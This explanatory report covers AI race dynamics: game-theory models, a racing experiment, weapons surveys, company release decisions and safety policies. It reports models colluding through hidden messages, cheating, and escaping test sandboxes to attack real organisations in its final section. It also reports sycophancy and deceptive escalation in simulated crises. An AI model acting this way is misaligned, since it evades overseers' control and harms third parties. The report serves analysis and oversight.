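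Gan assumed the speed at which labs develop AI and attributed to competition whatever impatience and the externality did not explain, so the result does not establish that commercial rivalry causes nine-tenths of the haste of real labs. Competition's share also changes with the level of danger. Averaged over the two possible orders of removing the causes, competition explains 65% of the extra risk from racing if the full-speed risk is 75%, but only 44% if it is 25%. If that risk is below about 12%, or the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no amount of competition makes labs choose the assumed speed. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of only 5 to 10%, though those researchers were not judging a takeoff at full speed.

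A single lab achieves little by holding back. If one of the three labs adopts the 0.06% share, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. This drop is 27% of the reduction a common rule would bring. The cautious lab removes only its own part of the danger, and the other two still compete with each other for the market.

Gan is equally doubtful about voluntary audits, such as those in the accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026. The accord sets no limit on speed. If audits led every lab to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, development would be less dangerous, so racing labs would put all of the remaining 75% into capability research, and the risk would fall only to about 54%. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%. If audits instead made safety research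 more productive, faster racing would undo roughly 26 to 34% of the gain.

This verdict covers only part of what audits do, because Gan's model cannot represent an auditor finding a dangerous flaw and persuading a lab to halt. Still, a fall from 75% to 54% would be large, and nothing in the model is a reason to refuse it.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

People who doubt that the United States and China could agree to slow down often call their rivalry a prisoner's dilemma. The race to the bottom in the release model is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side races whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both held back. The race driven by fear of missing out is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. Rivals in a prisoner's dilemma need a treaty with penalties, while those in an assurance game mainly need a way to see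 what the other side is doing.

Abraham and colleagues, who work at the US research organisation RAND, show that one model can produce either game. Two countries choose between a slower pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. A country that keeps to the slower pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x, less than one half, of being first. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

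(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and an assurance game if c is larger than the left-hand side. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the dividing line is a cost of 16:

| | Cost of 10 | Cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the slower pace | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one accelerates | 66 for it, 34 for its rival | 46 for it, 14 for its rival |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

If the harm from a disaster is set at 10, a country gains by accelerating while its rival holds back. If the harm is set at 30, the country loses by accelerating alone, but it still accelerates if it expects its rival to.

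This last result depends on the strong assumption that once one country accelerates, the other adds no further danger by accelerating too. If the second country's acceleration added another 30 in harm, its best choice would be to hold back even if its rival raced. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those that later work could change.

In another version of the model, the countries choose repeatedly until one of them reaches AGI. Cooperation is easier if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and the slower pace brings large benefits in the meantime, because a cheater then has more to lose from the end of cooperation. So if a country would gain from cheating in a single round, an agreement becomes harder to keep as AGI seems closer.

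*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar dividing line from fewer assumptions. If neither side builds superhuman AI, both get 0. If one succeeds, it gains W and the other loses W, but with probability q the winner loses control of its AI and both lose D instead. Against a rival that holds back, building is worth (1 − q)W − qD, which is less than 0 if q > W/(W + D). If D is nine times W, the game becomes an assurance game once the risk exceeds 10%. If D equals W, the risk must exceed 50%.

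The post responds to writers such as Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence between AI powers could work only if the chance of doom were "well north of 50%". Ash reasoned that a country can own nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building such an AI and using it are the same act, so the loser could not retaliate. Leopold Aschenbrenner had argued in 2024 that any arms control would be unstable because breaking out of it is too easy. The post argues that a country that fears losing control does not want to break out while its rival holds back.

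That reply is sound, but an assurance game does not make restraint safe. In the post's model, a side should hold back only if the chance that its rival will too exceeds (1 − q)W/(qD). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good (D = 9W) and the risk q is 20%, each side must be at least 44% sure of the other. At a risk of 11%, just past the dividing line, each must be about 90% sure. Verification therefore has to be close to perfect when the two sides see only a moderate danger.

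The values of W and D also depend on how each leader sees them. One reader of the post objected that a ruler or chief executive who expects superhuman AI to cure ageing might see victory as the difference between dying and living almost indefinitely. The two sides may also judge the risk differently. A government that thinks the warnings are exaggerated is in a prisoner's dilemma even if its rival is not, and the rival, knowing this, has no reason to trust it.

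Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Both countries would grow most if they cooperated, but each does best to sabotage the other. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan notes that the standard theory of investment predicts delay when uncertainty is extreme, yet both countries are speeding up while acknowledging that misaligned AGI could bring a global catastrophe. Tan explains this as a game of pre-emption, in which each side moves early to stop the other from moving first.

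### More rivals, one-sided restraint and openness

In most models with more than two developers, adding rivals makes matters worse. In Gan's calibration, the risk is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. The finding holds whether each new lab brings its own computing power, as in Gan's model, or the firms divide a fixed amount, as in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. If each new lab also adds a separate danger, the labs in Gan's model may slow down somewhat, but the total risk still rises in the cases calculated. A monopoly is not necessarily safe either, as the release model showed.

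The models differ on what happens when one developer holds back. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down too if the commitment is credible. In *Racing to Ruin*, a rival that has reached the ceiling stops as soon as it sees the other firm stop. In Gan's model, rivals respond only partially, and a small step back by one lab can make the others speed up if the market to be won is small relative to what the labs are worth anyway. Much of the difference comes from timing. Gan's labs fix one speed for the whole takeoff, so they can't reward restraint when they see it. Real labs can, which suggests that the 27% figure is too pessimistic where labs can observe one another well. But rivals in Gan's model also know for certain that the cautious lab will keep its word, and real rivals may not.

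The models reach different conclusions about openness, but they concern different kinds of information. Armstrong and colleagues find that it can be dangerous for teams to know how capable their rivals are. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* concerns knowledge of how fast a rival is moving, which lets others respond if it breaks an agreement. Gan considers labs that publish their research findings immediately, so that none can get ahead. Each lab would then bear the full danger that its research added, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. An outside evaluator who reported only whether a lab had kept to an agreed speed would provide the information Fudenberg and Koh want, while revealing little about the lab's capabilities, which is the information that worries Armstrong and colleagues.

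Gan's ideal is far from current practice. Labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals read what they publish. The model also covers only catastrophes caused by loss of control and omits misuse, which is perhaps the strongest objection to openness.

### Different motives, the same race

Armstrong's model would use the same number for enmity whether a team wants the profits for itself, dislikes its rival, or fears what a dictatorship would do with a working AI, though people would judge these motives very differently. The "prize" in Gan's model could likewise be money, fame, or the chance to make AI safer than a competitor would.

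A developer will race in a prisoner's dilemma, in an assurance game where it distrusts its rival, or when it sees no danger. Observers could distinguish these cases only by watching what the developer did after its rivals had verifiably stopped. Hassabis and Amodei's answers in January 2026 fit an assurance game, but the question was hypothetical and neither man had to give anything up by saying yes.

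## Experiments on racing, support for weapons and AI in simulated crises

The race models assume that developers and governments respond to what their rivals do. Researchers have tried to test this by having people play a racing game for money, and by telling survey respondents that a rival already has a weapon. Others have put AI models in charge of countries in simulated crises, which is relevant to the risk armed forces accept when they buy such models.

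### A race between paid volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited volunteers through the online platform Prolific and paired them. Each player ran an imaginary company. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved their company 1 step forward, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. They could see each other's past moves, earnings and position. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

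Unsafe moves also earned more in each round. If both players chose the safe move, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose the unsafe move, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the safe player earned 0.6. These sums were small compared with the prize of 100 units (£2), which went to the player with the most steps or was split if the two tied.

The danger was a "setback", in which a player lost everything earned in the race. Only players who won or tied could suffer one. The probability was the share of the player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had played unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

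In a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules, a player could expect the following number of units:

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always play safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always play unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| One unsafe move against a rival who always plays safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, two reckless players did no worse than two careful ones, so this version was hardly a dilemma. At 60% and 90%, constant racing left both players much worse off, but a single unsafe move was enough to beat a rival who never made one.

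Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting any data. They expected players to be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They also expected a player's taste for risk, which they measured with a choice between six gambles, to predict unsafe moves.

Neither prediction held. Players chose unsafe development about 56% of the time in both groups. At that rate, a winner's chance of losing everything was roughly one in three in one group and one in two in the other. This difference had no detectable effect on how people played, though the groups were too small to rule out a slight one.

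The researchers added the 10% group later, after players did not behave as their original model predicted. Its members played unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more than the others. But 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group, and the difference in unsafe play was no longer statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality, age and sex.

### What the players seemed to react to

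When the data did not support their predictions, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in it. Patterns found this way are weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because anyone who checks enough possible patterns will find some that arose by chance.

They used a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an unsafe move change with one circumstance while the others stay the same. It covered 2,888 decisions by 338 players, from the second round onwards. The rival's last move stood out: in a simple version of the regression, the odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high after an unsafe move by the rival as after a safe one. A player with a 50% chance of playing unsafe after the rival's safe move would thus have about a 70% chance after an unsafe one.

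The evidence about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is much weaker. The regression links being behind to more unsafe play mainly after rounds in which both players had been safe. Even then, the link is barely statistically significant in one version (p = 0.048) and not significant in another that leaves out the player's first move (p = 0.113). After players had made an unsafe move themselves, the estimates suggest they were more likely to play unsafe again if they were ahead.

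The effect of the rival's move is also less certain than it first appears. The researchers' preregistered statistical model allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout. In that model, an unsafe move by the rival raises the odds of an unsafe next move by only about a third, and the result just misses statistical significance (p = 0.057). Fernández Domingos and Han caution that the regression does not show that one move caused the next, because both depend on what happened earlier in the race.

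The pattern is still plausible because it fits older research. In repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments, many people copy their partner's last move, and their willingness to take risks only weakly predicts whether they cooperate.

### From players to companies and governments

Each player decided alone, with two minutes for each move and £2 to win. In a company, an engineer's doubts about a product can reach a safety team, lawyers and a board, any of whom may delay the release, though they may also all want to win. Higher stakes could make a company rush for the larger prize or slow down for fear of the larger loss.

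The effects of other differences are easier to predict. The players answered to no regulator and could not sign an agreement, so the experiment leaves out the main things that might restrain real rivals. On the other hand, a setback harmed only the player who suffered it. A company that can leave most of the damage to outsiders has less reason to be careful than these players did.

The rule that losers could not suffer a setback matters most, because a player who was behind and expected to lose risked nothing by playing unsafe and might catch up. In the models of a shared disaster, a company that cuts corners to catch up may ruin itself along with everyone else. The experiment therefore can't show whether fear of such a disaster would restrain a company that had fallen behind.

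The experiment also cannot show how much of the unsafe play came from competition, because every player had a rival and there was no comparison group that developed its technology alone. Unsafe moves paid more in each round, so some people might have chosen them even without a rival.

The experiment modestly supports rivalry between firms as an explanation, and counts slightly against the idea that developers take risks simply because they like risk. Players were more likely to play safe after their rival had, so if companies copy each other, one company's restraint could also spread.

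### Support for weapons that a rival already has

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz tested what would make Americans more willing to accept such weapons. Among respondents given no context, 48% opposed them, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure, according to Duck of Minerva's *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016). Support rose when Horowitz told other respondents, for example, that the weapons would protect US troops or work better than the alternatives.

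*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) summarizes Horowitz's study as showing that foreign competition could raise support too. Horowitz put this more strongly in a lecture, saying that people's moral qualms "go away" once they hear that adversaries are already developing and deploying the technology, according to a student newspaper report (*Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, The Colgate Maroon-News). That is probably an exaggeration, because Horowitz and Maxey found in later survey experiments for *Morally Opposed?* (2020) that moral concerns about autonomous weapons persisted.

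Charli Carpenter, whose earlier survey Horowitz had built on, objected in Duck of Minerva that he had tested only arguments in favour of the weapons. He had not, for instance, told anyone that the weapons might malfunction or kill civilians. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that some respondents had read that the weapons were no more effective than other weapons. He had left out scenarios in which they were worse because Carpenter had shown that most people already opposed the weapons, and he expected such scenarios to increase the opposition.

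Carpenter's objection is strong if the aim is to find out what the public believes about the morality of these weapons. It matters less here because governments that want a weapon do tell the public that an adversary has it, and Horowitz was testing whether such arguments work.

The closest later test is *AI on the Battlefield?*, with 2,500 US respondents. Support for lethal autonomous weapons rose when respondents were told that rivals were already developing them, but also when they were told that allies were. Fear of attack can't be the whole reason, since few Americans expect an ally to attack. Respondents may also take other countries' programmes as a sign that the weapons are acceptable, or that they will be developed anyway. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that support rose by about 15 percentage points in Brookings and Gallup polls when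 the question mentioned that other countries had such weapons or were developing them first.

However, foreign competition did not change support for international cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. A government could point to a rival's weapons to win support for its own, but this experiment gives no reason to think the public would then reject a treaty. The respondents' answers fit an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does too.

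The type of enemy seems to matter less. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues report a preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Support did not differ significantly between respondents who read about a terrorist group and those who read about an aggressive state, though it was higher in China than in the other three countries. This is compatible with the result about rivals' programmes, because the researchers varied the type of enemy but not whether it had autonomous weapons.

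Respondents in all four countries reacted similarly to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target. Lushenko reports that in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, an earlier experiment with 999 US citizens, that risk reduced approval more than anything else the researchers mentioned. People who accept an autonomous weapon because a rival has one may therefore turn against it if it makes mistakes.

### What senior officers trust

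Governments don't usually consult the public before they start a weapons programme, so the views of officers may matter more. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the armed forces draw future generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled military technology in a large war and rated how much they trusted the technology. Nine features varied at random across the descriptions, including the technology's precision, the number of civilian deaths, the rules that governed it and which other country had adopted it.

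Lushenko expected officers to trust AI more if China or Russia used it too, but he does not list adoption by adversaries among the main influences on trust. One of the main influences was precision. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Officers also trusted AI more if it left a human some control and came under international regulation.

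These results count against a simple arms race story, in which officers become less critical of the technology when a rival adopts it. But every description already concerned a war with a "peer adversary", so the officers had a dangerous rival in mind whichever one they read. An officer may also distrust an autonomous weapon but still want one because the other side has it.

### Language models in simulated crises

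In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne put three of the language models behind chatbots, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, through simulated nuclear crises that ran to more than 300 turns. According to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), the models reasoned about what the other side was thinking and used deception, and all three readily crossed nuclear thresholds. Payne concluded that the taboo on nuclear weapons was "no impediment" to escalation. All the simulations were in English, and *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* examines whether the cultural associations of another language can make models more restrained.

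Earlier models were less extreme in a broader game. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, acted as leaders of states. They could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another language model worked out the consequences. All five escalated early, sometimes suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and violent or nuclear actions were rare, although most models took some. Xu and colleagues got similar results in 2025 with 12 newer models.

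Comparing Payne's study with Rivera's doesn't show that newer models are more warlike, because Payne's simulations began in a nuclear crisis, while Rivera's included trade and diplomacy.

One objection is that the scenarios are artificial. A model trained on novels, films and accounts of war games may escalate because crises in stories usually escalate, and its simulated missile launches kill nobody. In Rivera's study, a language model also generated the consequences of the actions.

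A 2024 comparison with human players partly answers this. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in scenarios of a crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models' responses "can be more aggressive and significantly affected by changes in the scenario". The experts also knew that nobody would die, so the artificial setting alone does not explain the difference. It could still explain part of the difference if the experts played as they would in a real crisis and the models treated the scenario as fiction.

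The sensitivity to small changes may be the more serious problem for a military buyer. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) discusses research in which models changed their decisions when someone reworded a scenario or ran the same one again. If a model is that unstable, its average behaviour is a poor guide to the one answer a commander receives. The chance of seeing a rare failure also grows with repeated use. If one recommendation in 1,000 were wildly aggressive (an invented figure), a staff that consulted the model 500 times would have a 39% chance of receiving at least one.

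Buyers could have known about Rivera's results, which came out the year before the Pentagon awarded AI contracts to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in July 2025 (Axios, *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*, 2025). But the models in these simulations made the decisions themselves, so an army that uses a model to summarise documents doesn't take on the same risk. Asking a model for advice in a crisis carries some of that risk, and how much depends on whether officers would reject a bad recommendation.

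In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) studied how people handle such advice. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants judged from an aircraft's shape whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

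The cadets changed their answers roughly 40% less often than the public. They changed them nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been thoroughly tested as when told it was still in testing, while the description made little difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain this. However, the cadets were also better at the task from the start, getting 77% of their practice answers right against the public's 52%, so they needed advice less.

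Cadets can check the adviser's answer by looking at an aircraft's wings and tail. But a general who asks whether a show of force will make an enemy back down has no such check and must rely on how well the system has done in tests. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* warns that there is not yet a way to verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

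## Company documents on the release of consumer AI

Staff at AI companies often put their doubts about a product in writing before its release. Their emails, court testimony, incident reports and system cards (developers' published accounts of a model's tests and known faults) let readers compare what a company knew with what it decided. But lawyers choose exhibits that damage the other side, and reporters hear mostly from employees who lost an argument, so the public record probably underrepresents the good reasons for a release.

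### ChatGPT and the "second key"

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns its competitor xAI, sued OpenAI for abandoning its non-profit mission. The trial in spring 2026 made many of the founders' emails public. According to *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), The Verge's list of exhibits, Altman suggested in October 2015 that he and Musk form a Safety Board to act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. A month later, he wrote that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise humanity's safety.

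OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling its board. Helen Toner, then a director, testified that the board learned of the launch from social media, the Daily Journal reported. Another former director, McCauley, told the court that Altman had not informed the board, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

This evidence doesn't prove that OpenAI broke a safety rule. The 2015 emails only describe plans, and ChatGPT ran on a model much like those that software developers could already use, so OpenAI's managers may have considered the release minor. But the board had not heard about the launch beforehand, so it could not have objected.

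Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times in February 2023 that OpenAI's staff had about two weeks to prepare ChatGPT. According to the unnamed insiders he relied on, some leaders feared that a rival would release a chatbot first, and they also wanted feedback to help improve GPT-4, the stronger model they were testing.

The trial exhibits show that fear of Google's DeepMind shaped OpenAI years before it released a chatbot. Musk wrote in 2016 that founding OpenAI as a non-profit might have been a mistake, because it lacked urgency while DeepMind was moving fast. In 2020, Altman defended taking Microsoft's money by saying that OpenAI needed many billions of dollars to compete with DeepMind.

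The founders also feared what a rival might do if it succeeded. In 2017, co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that they shared Musk's concern that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". They had the same worry about Musk, who wanted control of the company. In Armstrong's race model, such fear of a rival is a high level of enmity, which makes a team accept more danger to avoid losing.

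Private messages from 2015 and 2016 are evidence against the idea that the warnings began as advertising. In 2015, Musk told Altman that AI might be the biggest near-term threat to humanity's existence and that he should act accordingly. In 2016, Hassabis objected by email that making AI open source was "actually very dangerous". Private emails can be tactical too, but OpenAI had no product to advertise then.

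Two weeks into the testimony, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) found no "smoking-gun" document. OpenAI's lawyers presented their own selection of private messages to portray Musk as power-hungry, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and that Musk said he would appeal. The claims concerned a charity and its money, so the jurors did not have to decide whether ChatGPT had been safe to release.

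### The answers from Microsoft and Google

In October 2022, before ChatGPT came out, a Microsoft vice president told the company's AI ethics staff that its chief executive and chief technology officer were pressing hard to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly, according to a recording that Platformer described in March 2023. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified at the Musk trial that GPT-4 went into Microsoft's Bing search engine in India before a safety board had reviewed it.

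Microsoft announced its Bing chatbot on 7 February 2023. The New York Times later quoted an internal email in which the Microsoft executive Sam Schillace called it a fatal error to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. He expected the first company to release a product to win in the long run, and thought its lead might be a matter of weeks. Schillace was describing the first-mover advantage in the release models, but his email alone doesn't establish why Microsoft's leaders chose that date.

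Within days, the chatbot had threatened some users and told Roose that it loved him. Microsoft responded by limiting each conversation to five exchanges, because long sessions could confuse the model. Microsoft had some earlier warning, since a user in India had complained on one of its support forums in November 2022 that the chatbot was rude.

Google's managers declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in December 2022, and the company opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023. Bloomberg reported that April that employees who tried Bard before its release had called it a pathological liar and warned that it gave dangerous advice on landing a plane and scuba diving. One asked the company not to launch it. According to Bloomberg, reviewers judged that Bard wasn't ready, and Jen Gennai, who led the team responsible for AI ethics, changed their assessment. Gennai replied that she had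 added to the list of risks and passed it to senior managers, who then approved a limited experimental release with safeguards.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) lists "acceleration risk", the danger that a release would push rivals to lower their safety standards. OpenAI consulted forecasters, who predicted that waiting another six months and announcing the model more quietly would reduce this risk. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work, and it released GPT-4 in March 2023 without the extra delay. By then, people had been using a version of GPT-4 in Bing for five weeks.

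OpenAI held back a finished model for half a year, so it did not put speed above everything else. But it also knew that releasing the model might make others less careful, and most of that harm would fall on people outside the company.

### GPT-4o, from launch to withdrawal

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations, on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. Members of the safety team told The Washington Post they had felt pressured to finish a new set of catastrophic-risk tests in about a week, and said the company had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. Jan Leike, who led research on controlling future AI systems, resigned that week and wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products".

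In the system card published in August, OpenAI rated the model's overall catastrophic risk as medium, low enough for release under its rules at the time. OpenAI also reported that some testers spoke to the model as if they had formed a bond with it, and planned to study whether users might become emotionally dependent. The company therefore knew of this possibility before the dispute over flattery began.

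On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o praise users excessively, encourage their doubts and anger, and urge them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company's account of the failure, explains that the training had given new weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well on the standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and trusted the results of the tests and the trial. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April and admitted that overruling the testers had been a mistake.

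OpenAI's account doesn't mention a rival. A company without competitors would also want people to enjoy its product and use it often, so this failure is better evidence of commercial motives in general than of a race. Competition did matter later that year. According to The New York Times, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen, and linked to a goal of raising daily users by 5%.

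### Companions and minors

The founders of Character.AI, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left Google in 2021 after it declined to release a chatbot they had built there. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that Google had judged the chatbot did not meet its safety and fairness standards. Their new company let users talk to invented characters. Google's decision delayed the product by only about a year, because the people who wanted to release it could leave.

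Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. Her complaint alleged that he had become dependent on a chatbot character and that the company had designed the product to keep children talking. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of the case go ahead. That November, Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026, it and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, leaving the central allegations without a verdict.

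The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They alleged that Altman had brought forward GPT-4o's launch to beat Google, and that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm without ever ending a conversation. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI conceded that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and a month later it introduced parental controls. It denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had broken its terms of use and that the complaint quoted his chats selectively.

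Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved written standards that allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages allowing such conversations after Reuters asked about them.

New Mexico, which is suing Meta over harm to children, published more internal messages in January 2026. In them, Meta's head of child safety policy argued in early 2024 against romantic AI characters presented as minors. Other employees wrote that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had rejected parental controls for the chatbots. According to one message, he wanted to block explicit conversations for younger teenagers. Meta accused the state of cherry-picking. The company suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters the same month.

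These lawsuits concern everyday harms rather than catastrophes, but they are relevant to the explanation that companies take risks because others suffer the harm. All three companies introduced stricter rules for young users after the public, the press or a court began to hold them responsible. It's hard to separate the effect of possible damages from that of bad publicity.

### What developers have written about careless rivals

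A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release. In April 2025, OpenAI added a section to its own, the *Preparedness Framework*, that allows it to "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires of itself if another developer releases a dangerously capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain "more protective" than the other developer.

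The argument is that a safeguard prevents less harm once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. If a terrorist can plan an attack with a rival's unguarded model, a refusal by ChatGPT saves fewer lives. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because a rival's unguarded model doesn't make OpenAI's model less likely to escape.

The clause promises safeguards stronger than the rival's, but if one developer releases a model with none, others with the same clause could reduce theirs to almost none, unless they judged that this raised the overall risk. OpenAI makes that judgement itself. Even when it does not invoke the clause, its internal safety group considers the risk from other companies' models when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient, so a rival's conduct could influence a release without any announcement.

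In the same revision, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it must test for, ten days before it released the update that made its model flatter users. The company reasoned that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and left it to other policies.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required it to "temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safety procedures, as quoted by PC Gamer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 24 February, no longer contains that unconditional promise. The company attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

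Anthropic thus removed the promise in anticipation of pressure from rivals. In a separate explanation, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it had put its existing safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost. It expected later ones to be harder, and cites a RAND report that describes protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". It also blames a political climate hostile to regulation, and tests that could not show whether a model had passed a danger threshold. A developer without rivals would still face the technical problems, but it could stop, as the old policy required.

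| Policy | Condition | What the developer undertakes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Its safeguards fall behind its models | Pause training |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | May lower its own safeguards, but must stay above the rival |
| Anthropic, 2026 | It has a clear lead | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
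| Anthropic, 2026 | All close rivals can show strong safety | Delay until it matches them |

Under the new policy, Anthropic does not promise to delay if several developers are close together and one of them is careless, which is the most dangerous situation in the race models. It still publishes risk reports and sets itself safety goals in that case. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers considered the change a broken commitment. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

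Anthropic gave up a promise central to its reputation and cited rivalry and the lack of binding rules as reasons, which is strong evidence for both explanations. But blaming competitors is also convenient, and Anthropic decides for itself whether it has a clear lead or whether its rivals are safe. Its stated position fits an assurance game, in which each party prefers to cooperate if the others do.

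### What the companies did after the break-ins of 2026

Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that it had detected an autonomous attack, and days later OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible, according to *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI found it had inadvertently trained the models to cheat and to communicate with one another, and that they had been leaving each other messages since May (*OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*).

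The disclosure led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its test runs. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes three cases in which Claude models, told that they had no internet access, reached the internet through a misconfigured test and entered the systems of outside organisations. In one case, the model identified its target as real and continued the attack. In another, it published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. In the third, the model stopped once it judged that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

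At first, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it conceded that the models had also explained away evidence that the internet was real and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described both tendencies in earlier system cards. In September, it disclosed a fourth case that its first search had missed, and found no more in 481 million transcripts, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The first account was therefore the most favourable to the company, though Anthropic corrected it publicly.

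OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial, error and reward, for two weeks on models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. Anthropic suspended its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It had begun some repairs in April, before the break-ins, when it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

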